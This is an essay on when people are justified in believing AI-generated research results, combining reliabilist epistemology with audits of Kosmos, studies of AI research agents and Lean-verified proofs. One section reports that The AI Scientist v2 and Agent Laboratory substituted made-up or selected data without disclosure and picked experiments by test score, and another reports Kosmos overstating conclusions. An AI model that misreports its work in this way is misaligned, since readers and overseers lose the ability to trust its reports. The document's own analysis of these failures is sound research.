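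One objection to the third step is that hardly anyone gives an image recogniser static to classify, so static should hardly count towards its reliability. This holds whether reliability means success in actual use or in realistic circumstances, a question Goldman left open. A reliabilist can then call the system reliable without adopting a special range. A better example from Buijsman is programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that accuracy was about 99 per cent for white men and as low as 65.3 per cent for another group. Such programs receive photographs of all kinds of people, so their success rate in actual use lies between these figures and is misleading about both groups.

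### How to fix the range

Developers already choose a range when they test a system. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that if the test cases are a random sample from some population, the success rate on them is an unbiased estimate of the success rate on future cases from that population, but it implies nothing about cases from a different population.

The guarantee also holds only if the developers did not use the test cases to choose the system. Suppose they try 50 prompts on 200 questions, and each prompt has a true success rate of 80 per cent. If the prompts fail independently, the best of them will typically score about 86 per cent, which overstates its true success rate.

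A user whose picture does not come from the tested population needs some other way to choose the range. Buijsman considers Peter Graham's idea that what counts is reliability in normal circumstances, those in which a process acquired its function of producing true beliefs. For a trained network, these would be circumstances like the ones in its training data. But the data may omit normal cases. A few pieces of black and white tape on a stop sign made one system read it as a speed limit sign, and signs with tape on them are not abnormal. The designers' intentions are no better a guide, because designers may hope for more than their system can do or be surprised by how much it can do, as OpenAI's probably were by the language model GPT-3. An everyday notion of normality doesn't help with the gender programs either, because most faces are normal, including those the programs often get wrong.

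Buijsman's proposal restricts the range in two ways. First, the inputs must be similar to the actual input. If the photograph shows a white man, the relevant cases are mostly photographs of other white men. One way to measure similarity is to divide the difference between two inputs on each variable by how much that variable usually varies, then add up the results. Without the division, a difference in income between loan applicants would far outweigh a difference in age. Second, the inputs may differ from the actual one only in plausible ways, which excludes a face with a third eye.

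The beliefs must also have similar contents. If the system reports a hammer, the relevant cases are those in which it reports a hammer or misses one. This matters because image recognisers identify teapots, cats and hammers well but screens and printers poorly.

The range must not be too small. Lyons discusses someone who multiplies numbers by adding them. This method gives the right answer for 2 × 2, so it would be perfect if the range contained only that case. The system's success must also be more than luck. David Henderson and Terence Horgan describe Fortuna, who is in an area full of fake barns where, by chance, every yellow building is a real barn. The first barn she saw was yellow, so she now believes that every yellow building is a barn. She is right every time, but most people would not call her justified. Buijsman agrees, though he leaves defining non-accidental success for later.

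Buijsman's proposal is sensible, but it needs a measure of similarity, and there are many. Two photographs may show people of the same sex and skin colour in very different light, or people of different sexes and skin colours in the same light. A measure that gave most weight to lighting would put all the faces photographed indoors into one range, and the program's success rate over that range would again be misleading about both groups. Buijsman says that the range must not depend on where the system succeeds. But people know to separate these faces by sex and skin colour partly because researchers found that the programs' error rates differ between those groups.

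### Which world counts

Reliabilists also disagree about which possible world the cases should come from. In the new evil demon problem, a demon deceives Renée about everything she seems to perceive. Lyons lists the main answers in *Algorithm and Parameters*. If only the believer's own world counts, as Goldman suggested in 1979, Renée's beliefs are unjustified. Goldman also considered counting the actual world, where perception works well, which would make her beliefs justified. But then beliefs formed by clairvoyance in a world where it works would be unjustified because clairvoyance fails in ours, which seems unfair to the people there.

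Goldman later answered that reliability should be judged in "normal worlds", which fit people's general beliefs about the actual one. Ernest Sosa and Comesaña combined reliability in the believer's world with reliability in the actual world, so that Renée's beliefs can be justified in one sense and not in the other. Henderson and Horgan require reliability across a wide range of possible worlds. Graham objects that this is too demanding a standard for perception. Some birds recognise a mate by the colour of its beak, which works where they live but would fail in many other places.

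Buijsman treats this as a separate dispute, because whichever world counts, someone still has to say which cases in it matter. He is right, but a similar choice can arise without a demon. For example, a shop manager in early 2020 might have relied for years on an accurate sales-forecasting program and not yet have heard of the pandemic. She is justified in believing its latest forecast if the conditions it was built for count, but not if current conditions do. Unlike Renée, she can find out that something is wrong by comparing last week's forecast with last week's sales.

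### Beebe's statistical rule

The second step of Buijsman's argument assumes a broad process type. A critic could say that the user's belief comes from a narrower one, such as "believing this system about ordinary photographs of dogs". That process may be reliable over all its cases, in which case nobody needs a special range. So the argument also depends on how the generality problem is solved.

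In 2004 James Beebe proposed a rule that selects narrow types. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson 2013) sets it out in two steps. The first requires all members of a type to solve the same information-processing problem, use the same procedure and run on the same cognitive architecture (a set of basic mental capacities). "Seeing" fails this test because people solve many different problems by sight. But more than one type can pass, because if some way of recognising trees passes, so does the same way of recognising trees on a Wednesday.

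The second step gets rid of irrelevant details such as the day of the week. A feature F is statistically relevant to a type T if

P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T).

A type is homogeneous if no such feature divides it, and Beebe selects the broadest homogeneous type to which the token belongs. Light and distance are part of the type because people recognise trees better in good light and from close up, but the day of the week is not, since it presumably doesn't affect how well they recognise trees.

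This rule seems to give the right verdicts on Buijsman's user. The system follows the same procedure for every picture, so the first step leaves a single broad type. The second step divides that type by whether the picture is blurred, whether someone has tampered with it, and whether the object is in an unusual position. The user would be justified in believing there is a bus when the bus is upright, but not when it is lying on its side.

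Dutant and Olsson prove that the rule makes every true belief justified and every false one unjustified, if it selects a type at all:

1. Suppose the rule selects T for a true belief. T must then be homogeneous.
2. Let T+ contain only those members of T that produced true beliefs. The success rate of T+ is 1.
3. If the success rate of T were below 1, belonging to T+ would be statistically relevant, and T would not be homogeneous.
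4. So the success rate of T is 1.
5. By the same reasoning, the type selected for a false belief has a success rate of 0.

Nelson, who reached a mathematical truth by confused reasoning, would therefore be justified. So would someone who believed the system's output about an overturned bus on the rare occasion when that output was correct.

Ignoring small differences in success rate doesn't help. If T contains both true and false beliefs, its success rate differs from either 0 or 1 by at least 0.5, so some subdivision always makes a large difference. Counting only features that move the success rate across the threshold for reliability doesn't help either, because T+ raises any unreliable type above that threshold.

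A more promising repair comes from the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability inspired Beebe. Salmon excluded subdivisions identifiable only by referring to the outcome, which rules out T+. But Dutant and Olsson imagine that Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple, so he is often right when he is near maples. Being near maples is a statistically relevant feature that doesn't mention whether his belief is true, so it may be included under the repaired rule, and his belief would then count as justified. The same problem arises if someone uses a broken image recogniser that answers "dog" to every picture on a folder of dog photographs. The repaired rule depends on how likely the belief is to be true in these particular circumstances, and that likelihood can be high through luck.

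Dutant and Olsson also show that there may be no single broadest type. Suppose a process succeeds whenever the light is good or the object is near, and fails otherwise. The types "in good light" and "near the object" are then both homogeneous, and neither includes the other. This problem is less serious, because here both types have the same success rate and so lead to the same verdict.

Kampa (2018), in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, accepts that Dutant and Olsson refuted Beebe and offers a replacement that he says avoids their objections while keeping what was attractive in Beebe's approach. Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, argues that the replacement fails. It is difficult for any statistical rule of this kind to separate upright buses from overturned ones without also giving a broken program credit for being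 used on the right folder.

### Evidence and context

For Comesaña, the relevant type is "believing p on the basis of E", where E is the believer's evidence. Buijsman's user believes that there is a dog because the system classifies the picture as a dog, and she would have the same evidence if the system were given static and classified it the same way. Her type therefore includes every picture that the system classifies as a dog. Whether she is justified depends on how many of those pictures show one, which again depends on the range of pictures considered. If she also knows that someone has just taken the picture with an ordinary camera, that knowledge is part of her evidence and her type is narrower.

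Lyons objects that Comesaña's rule ignores how a person gets from the evidence to the belief. It would put two people with the same evidence in the same type, even if one reasoned well and the other badly. The problem is worse for mathematical truths. If p is a theorem, every belief in p is true, so believing p has a perfect success rate whatever the evidence, and Nelson would again be justified. For research results in general, though, the rule has a practical advantage, because a user can tell which class her own evidence puts a result in.

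Mark Heller rejects the demand for a fixed rule, holding that the relevant type varies with the context in which someone says that a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. An engineer discussing overturned vehicles may have "recognising vehicles in unusual positions" in mind, while a salesman means "recognising vehicles". On Heller's view, both can speak truly when the engineer denies that the user is justified and the salesman says that she is.

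Conee and Feldman reply that conversations rarely single out one type. *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (Olsson, 2016) quotes an example in which Jones says he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key. If he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which process he means, because he has just listed the options. People who say that a belief is justified seldom provide such a list. Heller may still be right about how people use the word "justified". But learning that the engineer and the salesman are both right does little to help a user decide whether to believe a result.

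### Everyday categories and psychological processes

Olsson thinks Conee and Feldman underestimate how much people agree when they classify ways of forming beliefs. Psychologists have found that people who see a kitchen chair usually call it a chair, rather than furniture or a kitchen chair. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues explained this in 1976 as a compromise between simplicity and usefulness. A person who knows that something is a chair knows that it has legs and a seat and that she can sit on it. She would learn almost nothing from "furniture," and "kitchen chair" would add little to "chair." Olsson expects the same pattern with ways of forming beliefs, so that people will say someone saw a tree rather than that she perceived it or saw it clearly.

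He proposed an experiment in which one group judges whether people in various everyday situations have justified beliefs, and another group judges whether those people formed their beliefs reliably. His colleague Martin Jönsson ran similar experiments. Participants agreed to a significant extent, and in some cases unanimously, on how to classify the belief-forming processes, and judgements of reliability correlated closely with judgements of justification.

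Goldman challenges Olsson with a case in which John sees Susan but something partly blocks his view. Seeing is reliable, but seeing a partly hidden person is not. Yet only Susan's body is hidden, and recognising someone whose face is in full view is reliable. Each more specific description of the process reverses the verdict. Olsson answers with a two-step rule. The first step is to take the most specific category that people have available and note whether it is reliable. The second is to choose the broadest category that includes the process and has the same verdict. John's process counts as seeing if the obstruction is insignificant, and as obstructed seeing if it hides Susan's face.

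Lyons replies that Olsson sets no limit on how specific a category can be. The narrowest contains only John's present belief, so the rule would again make every true belief justified. Olsson expects people to run out of new categories quickly, which is realistic but makes the verdict depend on when they stop. Lyons also points out that a theory of how people judge justification need not be a theory of which beliefs are justified. Most people would probably say that Buijsman's user believes there is a dog "because the AI says so", but that category would include the overturned buses however widely people agreed on it.

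Lyons's own solution takes its types from psychology. Two process tokens belong to the same type if they follow the same algorithm with the same parameter values. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. Looking up the answer in a table, repeated addition and the method taught in school are three different algorithms for multiplication. Parameters are general variables, such as attention, mood and lighting, that affect mental processing according to psychological laws.

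The laws prevent the types from becoming too narrow. There is presumably no psychological law about seeing cows on a Tuesday, so the day is not a parameter. The truth of a belief isn't a parameter either, because it doesn't affect the processing that produces the belief. There is also a limit to how finely the algorithms can be divided. Lyons thinks that recognising dogs and recognising cats belong to the same process if brain damage couldn't destroy one ability without destroying the other.

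Lyons's theory avoids Dutant and Olsson's proof, but nobody can yet apply it in full. Lyons says that when his uncle comes to believe something he heard on television, the relevant process includes hearing, understanding and accepting testimony, and perhaps a parameter for how much his uncle likes the channel. Psychologists don't yet know enough to complete this description. For Buijsman's user, the relevant process under this theory is a broad type, because she reads the label and believes it in the same way whether the bus is upright or on its side, and the system also follows the same procedure in both cases.

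Buijsman needs that verdict for his second step. Lyons distinguishes two questions that he says a complete theory must answer: which process produced a belief, and which environment its reliability depends on. Buijsman's range can be understood as an answer to the second. In practice it makes little difference whether upright buses are described as part of the process or part of its environment, because either way someone has to decide which pictures to count in judging reliability.

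### A problem for every theory

Several philosophers reply that every theory of justification has to solve the generality problem. Kampa remarks that a solution would then be in everyone's interest. Comesaña points out that evidentialists such as Conee and Feldman need to explain what it is to base a belief on one's evidence, which he thinks raises a similar difficulty. Michael Bishop argues that every theory must allow a person to reason that her belief is probably true because she formed it in a reliable way. To reason like this, she has to choose how to describe the way she formed it.

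Bishop's argument is especially convincing for a user of AI. An evidentialist who treats a system's 94 per cent success rate as evidence for its latest result must still choose a class of results, because the strength of that evidence depends on whether the rate covers results of this kind. But the argument doesn't make process reliabilism an adequate definition of justification, since a problem that everyone has may still be unsolved. Evidentialists also face the problem only when a belief rests on a success rate, while reliabilists hold that every justified belief depends on one.

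Research results may be the hardest beliefs to classify. In *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Baker-Hytch argues that no process type gives the right verdict on some beliefs formed by complex inference to the best explanation, in which someone compares rival explanations of a body of evidence. For example, a pipeline might draw a conclusion from 40 papers and three data sets. Hardly any other conclusion will come from a similar combination, and a class broad enough to include many such inferences will mix good ones with bad.

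### One result at five levels

An invented example shows how much the choice of class can matter. A pipeline has analysed hospital records and concluded that patients who take two particular drugs together fall more often. A pharmacist wants to know whether she may believe this without checking the analysis, and she requires a success rate of at least 90 per cent. People have checked many randomly chosen earlier results. Each class in the table is part of the one above it.

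| How she describes the process | Results checked | Right | Success rate | At least 90 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model output | 40,000 | 28,800 | 72% | No |
| Output of this model | 6,000 | 5,460 | 91% | Yes |
| This model with this prompt | 1,000 | 860 | 86% | No |
| This model, prompt and tool set | 400 | 380 | 95% | Yes |
| This model, prompt and tool set, on questions about drug combinations | 12 | 9 | 75% | No |

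The verdict changes at every step, perhaps for ordinary reasons. The model may be better than most, the prompt may ask for surprising findings, which are more often false, and the tools may include statistical software that prevents many mistakes. Reliability can also differ between kinds of question or statement, and evaluators found such differences in the reports of Kosmos, an automated research system.

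The theories disagree about which process is relevant in the pharmacist's case. If people would describe her as believing something "because an AI said so", Olsson's approach puts her near the top of the table. Comesaña's answer depends on whether the report told her which model and tools produced the result. Buijsman would look for similar questions with similar answers, which points to the last row, but he also wants a range of reasonable size. Beebe's rule rejects the first four rows because each contains a part with a different success rate, and it would not accept the fifth either, where nine results were right and three were wrong.

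The last row describes her case best, but it contains only 12 results. Nine of them were right, which gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate of about 43 to 95 per cent. For the 400 results in the row above, the interval is about 92 to 97 per cent. Even if the pipeline were right about drug combinations 90 per cent of the time, it would have about a one in nine chance of making at least three mistakes in 12 results. If she narrowed the class further, to these two drugs in this hospital, she might have no checked results at all.

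She should also ask why she singled out drug combinations. If she did so because the question is about them, the three errors are a good reason for caution. If she went looking for a group with many errors, the errors mean much less. Suppose the 400 results fall into 33 types of question with about 12 results each, and the pipeline has a 95 per cent success rate on every type. The chance that at least one type will contain three or more errors is still nearly 50 per cent.

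The obvious remedy is to check more results about drug combinations. These make up only 3 per cent of the pipeline's results, so she would have to check about 3,300 results chosen at random to get 100 of them. Sampling that type of question separately would take far fewer checks. Until someone does so, her precise success rate covers a class that may be too broad, and the rate for drug combinations remains very uncertain.

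### Neural networks and reference classes

Statisticians and philosophers of probability call this difficulty the reference class problem. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates it with Charles Shonubi, whom officials caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The first estimate multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, using a reference class that contained only Shonubi. A court rejected this for lack of specific evidence. The next estimate used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. But Shonubi also belonged to the classes of all smugglers, airline passengers and toll collectors, and each of these would have given a different total.

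Hans Reichenbach recommended in 1949 that people use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. Salmon preferred the broadest class that takes account of every feature known to be relevant and no irrelevant ones. With ordinary statistical methods, including all the relevant features often leaves too few cases. A model with many variables and few cases can overfit, meaning that it fits the original data almost perfectly but predicts new cases badly.

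Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes escape this trade-off. Some use thousands of features, fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases accurately. He compares this to drawing a sound inference from a very narrow class. If he is right, the pharmacist might not have to choose a row of the table. Someone could instead train a network on the checked results to predict whether a new result is correct, using the prompt, the tools, the type of question, the amount of data and many other features.

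Such a prediction would be an estimate of how likely this particular result is to be true, given what is known about it. Dutant and Olsson deny that this kind of probability determines whether a belief is justified, because it can be high by luck. But someone deciding whether to act on the result would want to know that probability.

The method needs many checked results, and the pharmacist has only 400 from the pipeline in its present form. It also assumes that new results come from the same population as the checked ones. Grote and colleagues point out that a network can fit pure noise well during training and then fail on new data, so someone would have to test this network on results left out of its training. The network would then have its own tested range, and a question about a kind of drug absent from the checked results could fall outside it.

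## Kosmos and the accuracy of automated research reports

Scientists have checked 102 statements from Kosmos, a research system built by Edison Scientific, compared with the 400 checked results in the invented example of the pharmacist. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, who presented the system in *Kosmos* in November 2025, reported that the scientists found 79.4 per cent of the statements accurate. The rate was much lower for statements that interpret results, which are often the ones a reader most wants to believe.

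### How Kosmos produces a report

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a data set. In one run, the objective was to find out which chemical changes protect mouse brains when body temperature drops, and the data were measurements from the brains of 17 mice.

Kosmos then works in cycles, starting up to ten tasks in each. A data-analysis agent writes and runs code for some tasks, and a literature-search agent reads papers for the others. Summaries of their findings go into a shared store, which Mitchener and colleagues call a world model, and Kosmos uses it to propose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and involves an average of 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the notebook containing the relevant code. These citations make the statements easier to check, but someone still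 has to follow them.

In a run on heart disease, Kosmos and a group of researchers separately looked for proteins that might cause scarring of the heart muscle. Each found 32 that passed the statistical threshold, and 31 of these were the same. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant affects one of the proteins by disrupting a particular binding site, but the databases that predict such sites list none at that position. In the mouse run, Kosmos reproduced the main findings of the original study, but then tried to rule out a rival explanation using data that could not test it, because they recorded how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the brain was making it.

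Both runs are among seven that the company selected to show what Kosmos can do, so they can't show how often it succeeds. People also helped to produce at least one of the seven, a run on Alzheimer's disease. Researchers compared the reports from two stages of the run, preferred the earlier one, and wrote new titles and summaries before Kosmos generated the final version. They tested the run's main claim by giving it to the data-analysis agent five times, and the agent supported the claim every time. But Kosmos uses the same agent, so this test has the same weakness as using a copy of a model to check the model's work.

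### The audit

The 102 statements came from three reports that Mitchener and colleagues describe as representative. Expert scientists judged whether each statement was supported or refuted, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for it. They checked statements based on data by running their own analysis, and statements based on the literature by looking for support in published papers. Synthesis statements, the third type, interpret or combine other findings.

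The paper gives the results as percentages. The table adds the whole numbers that are consistent with those percentages, and 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated in the same way as the pharmacist's.

| Type of statement | Checked | Supported | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% | 73–94% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% | 63–94% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% | 34–80% |
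| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% | 70–87% |

A sample of 19 synthesis statements would contain 11 or more supported ones only about 2.5 per cent of the time if the true rate were 34 per cent, and 11 or fewer about 2.5 per cent of the time if it were 80 per cent. Rates between these limits are reasonably compatible with the audit, so it does not show whether most of Kosmos's synthesis statements would pass.

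Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the statements as independent. If Kosmos mislabels some mice, every statement that depends on those mice may be wrong. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items per group and r is the correlation between items in the same group. With an average of 34 statements per report, and if r were only 0.1, the 102 statements would carry about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the interval for the overall rate would widen to about 58 to 93 per cent.

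The evaluators could also answer "unsure". If they did so because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it or supplied more information, then asked for a definite verdict. This is a sensible way to check whether Kosmos was right, but an ordinary reader has to work with the unclear version.

### Why the overall rate is wrong for a synthesis statement

The overall accuracy rate is an average of the rates for the three types of statement, weighted by how many of each the sample contained. Fewer than a fifth were synthesis statements. If half had been, with the rest divided equally between the other two types, the overall rate would have been about 71 per cent, even though Kosmos would have been just as accurate on each type.

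Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* nevertheless tells customers that 79.4 per cent of the system's "conclusions" are accurate. Most of the audited statements reported the result of one analysis or something already in the literature, so they were not conclusions in the ordinary sense. A reader who wants to know why cooling protects the brain will rely on a synthesis statement, and 57.9 per cent of the synthesis statements in the audit were accurate.

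The gap is probably not due to chance. The evaluators refuted 21 of the 102 statements, including eight of the 19 synthesis statements. If the errors had fallen at random, eight or more would have been among the synthesis statements only about 1.6 per cent of the time. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators noticed that it often makes excessively strong claims. In one refuted statement, Kosmos interpreted a small change in mouse brain fats as an adaptation to cold. Certain fats made up 31.0 per cent of the total in cooled mice and 30.0 per cent in those kept warm, but the untreated mice fell in between, and the evaluator doubted that such a small difference was meaningful.

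SciConBench, a benchmark that compares agents' scientific conclusions with ones written by experts, provides some evidence of the same weakness elsewhere. The best agent in its original study scored 0.337 out of 1 for factual content. The score normally also penalises an agent for leaving out facts that the experts included, so it is not an accuracy rate.

Even 57.9 per cent overestimates how often a synthesis statement is true. Evaluators were instructed to assume that the findings behind the statement were correct and to judge only whether it was a reasonable inference from them. The audit therefore measured something close to conditional reliability. Suppose a synthesis statement depends on one data-analysis statement and one literature statement, and that errors are independent. The chance that both are correct and the inference is reasonable is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41 per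 cent. This isn't the rate at which synthesis statements are true, because a conclusion can be true by luck when a premise is false, or false when the inference is reasonable. But a reader who requires a process to be right well over half the time has no good reason to believe a synthesis statement from Kosmos without checking it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a company improves a system like Kosmos and claims that fewer than 1 per cent of its statements are wrong. An auditor checks n statements at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean audit is

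(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this probability equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. If n random audits find no errors, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. With 100 clean audits, that limit is about 3 per cent. Claiming a rate below 1 per cent requires about 300, as it did for the owner of the 100 approved results.

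If the auditor finds one error, she needs about 475 audits in total to support the same claim, and with two errors she needs about 630. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 audits without an error. An auditor should therefore expect to check more than 300 statements unless the system's true error rate is far below the claimed one.

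The rule also assumes that the auditor catches every error. If she catches only half, an error rate of 2 per cent looks like 1 per cent to her, and 300 clean audits support only the claim that the error rate is below 2 per cent.

Such an audit would be expensive, but a company could afford it. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for a data analysis. At that rate, repeating 300 analyses would take 600 hours, or about three and a half months of one person's work. Synthesis statements would take longer if the auditor also had to check whether their premises were true, and some would need a new experiment.

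### What a random sample requires

The rule applies only to the set of results from which the auditor drew her sample. She needs a complete list of those results, including any that the pipeline's owner would prefer not to publish, and she must give each one the same chance of selection. She should choose after the results are final, so that the ones she will check can't get more care than the rest. She also has to reach a verdict on every result she chooses. If she drops the ones that are hardest to check, the remaining sample will probably have a lower error rate than the full list.

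Kosmos's audit met some of these conditions. The instructions to the evaluators describe the statements as a random sample from a report, but the three reports were themselves selected, and sampling randomly within them doesn't make them typical of all Kosmos reports. One statement from each of 102 randomly chosen reports would have been much better evidence about Kosmos in general than 34 from each of three.

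The rule of three doesn't apply to Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarm results either. They found no major error in the part they checked, but they do not present that part as a random sample. They have released the agents' unedited output as of 25 September 2026, so anyone with the expertise could check a random sample of it.

The inference does not extend to a new subject, even if the original sample was perfect. Suppose 300 random audits are clean, and 15 of them concern radiation biology. The rule puts the error rate for the whole mixture below about 1 per cent, but for radiation biology alone it gives a limit of only 3/15, or 20 per cent. If none of the 300 concern radiation biology, the audits set no limit on the error rate there. Someone may still expect similar accuracy, for instance because the data have the same form and the same software can analyse them, but she then relies on those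 reasons as well as on the audits.

Mitchener and colleagues found that Kosmos worked best on clearly labelled, well-formatted data, and that its results depended on how they prepared the data. It handled raw images and raw genetic sequences poorly. Its accuracy on three tidy data sets is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it would be on a hospital's unsorted files.

*When AI Does Science* (2025) tested Kosmos in radiation biology and found one well-supported discovery, one plausible but unproven lead and one false result. Three results are too few to show that Kosmos is worse in this field. If each result had a 79.4 per cent chance of being well supported, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that no more than one of the three was well supported. If each had a 57.9 per cent chance, that figure would be about 38 per cent. The evaluation also reused the data that Kosmos had analysed,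 so it could confirm a pattern in those data but not its cause.

Kosmos may also change. When Edison Scientific announced that the drug company Pfizer would use the system, it emphasised Kosmos's ability to learn continuously. Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery* quotes the company's chief executive as promising that every experiment will improve the underlying models. If so, customers are not using the version that the scientists audited in 2025. The newer version may be better, but an update that improves answers to one kind of question can worsen answers to another, and only a new audit would show how accurate the system is now. Edison Scientific's *FAQ* gives only a general figure of above 75 per cent expert agreement for outputs such as data analysis, and adds that this is difficult to quantify definitively.

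### Undisclosed choices in two AI Scientist systems

An audit of finished statements shows how often a pipeline goes wrong but not always where. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked inside Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. The researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen during training. Each item was a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether to accept or reject it.

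They first tested for data leakage, in which information from the test cases gets into training and inflates the score. They secretly gave 20 or 30 per cent of the test cases the wrong label, so a method that used the data properly could score no more than about 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system leaked test data into training. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs and 97.48 per cent in another, because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller selection or with data it made up. Its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs and did not disclose it in either paper. Readers of the papers that omitted the change would have taken the scores as results on the original data.

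Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems deliberately picked the measure that made their results look best, but the systems' choices were often arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only one of two equally good measures in all 20 runs when the instructions listed that measure first, but usually reported both when the instructions listed the other first. The AI Scientist v2 used neither of the requested measures in 16 of 40 runs.

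The clearest fault was that the systems let test scores influence which experiments they selected, a choice researchers are supposed to make from training and validation data alone. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five experiments and asked it to choose the best. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results. Afterwards, it chose that experiment 49 per cent of the time, because that experiment now had the best test score. Agent Laboratory chose the same experiment 1 per cent of the time before the reversal and 10 per cent after. When a system selects experiments by test score, the score it reports will tend to be too high, as it was for the best of the 50 prompts.

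These faults are hard to find in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify flawed projects in a collection where half were flawed, some because the researchers had inserted the flaws. The model was right 51 per cent of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent of the time when given the code and the logs of each run. If one project in ten were flawed, 9.6 per cent of those the model passed after reading only the paper would still be flawed, so the check would achieve almost nothing. With the code and logs, the figure would fall to about 3.3 per cent, although the model would also reject 30 per cent of the sound projects. The comparison supports their recommendation that journals require logs and code for AI-generated papers, but it doesn't show how well a human expert would do with the paper alone.

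### Good engineering and two rejected papers

The systems in that study used models from 2025 or earlier. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, much more time and money. They took their research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have found the answers online. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tables of data meets data unlike those it was trained on. For each question, an agent had six days, 3,000 dollars of model usage and access to powerful processors. Researchers from the original papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents had written.

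The agents did nearly all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. People had to fix one software bug. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main failures were in judgement. Both began with sensible hypotheses, often close to the original authors' own, and abandoned them after small tests on hand-made or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Each agent spent less than half of its budget for model usage.

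Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same problems but listed them among lots of minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer can distinguish good papers from bad ones or simply rejects everything.

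Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them. They plan to test newer models.

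The statements in a rejected paper may still be true. One reviewer found a result in the personas paper potentially interesting, and Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents had dropped their more exciting claims when experiments failed to support them. A pipeline that narrows its claims can raise the proportion that are true while making little progress on the question it was given. A reader could be justified in believing every statement in a very cautious paper that does not answer her question. Kosmos, by contrast, tends to claim too much.

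## OpenAI's mathematical proofs of 2026, with and without formal verification

A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, but it can't check a claim about mouse brains this way. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts, and fewer than half of their main results had a Lean version. A reader who has examined none of this work can have good grounds for believing some of it and poor grounds for believing the rest.

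### What Lean checks and what it leaves open

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. An author states a theorem in Lean and supplies a proof, usually with commands that fill in small steps automatically. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the rules of logic. The check does not depend on who found the proof, so a model that is wrong nine times out of ten can keep trying until the kernel accepts an attempt, and that proof will be as sound as one by a careful mathematician.

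The reader can therefore set aside the model's success rate, but she still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the translation of the statement. The kernel could contain a bug, though a second kernel written by different programmers can repeat the check. Most mathematics in Lean assumes only three standard axioms, but an author can add more, including the theorem she wants to prove, or write "sorry" in place of a missing argument. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so both are easy to detect. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the proofs of ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 used only the standard axioms and were rechecked by an independent kernel.

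The translation is harder to check, because Lean has no access to what a mathematician meant. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes making sure the formal statement is equivalent to the one people set out to prove as the crucial part of verification that they still have to do. In January 2026, members of the Lean community (2026) discussed a man's claim to have solved the fluid problem using a Lean statement from a public repository. Tomas Skrivan thought the statement was wrong, partly because a quantity T, apparently the time up to which a solution lasts, was a real number and so finite, whereas the problem is about all future time. Mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time. If the formal statement required only that, Lean would accept a proof of it, and the real problem would still be open.

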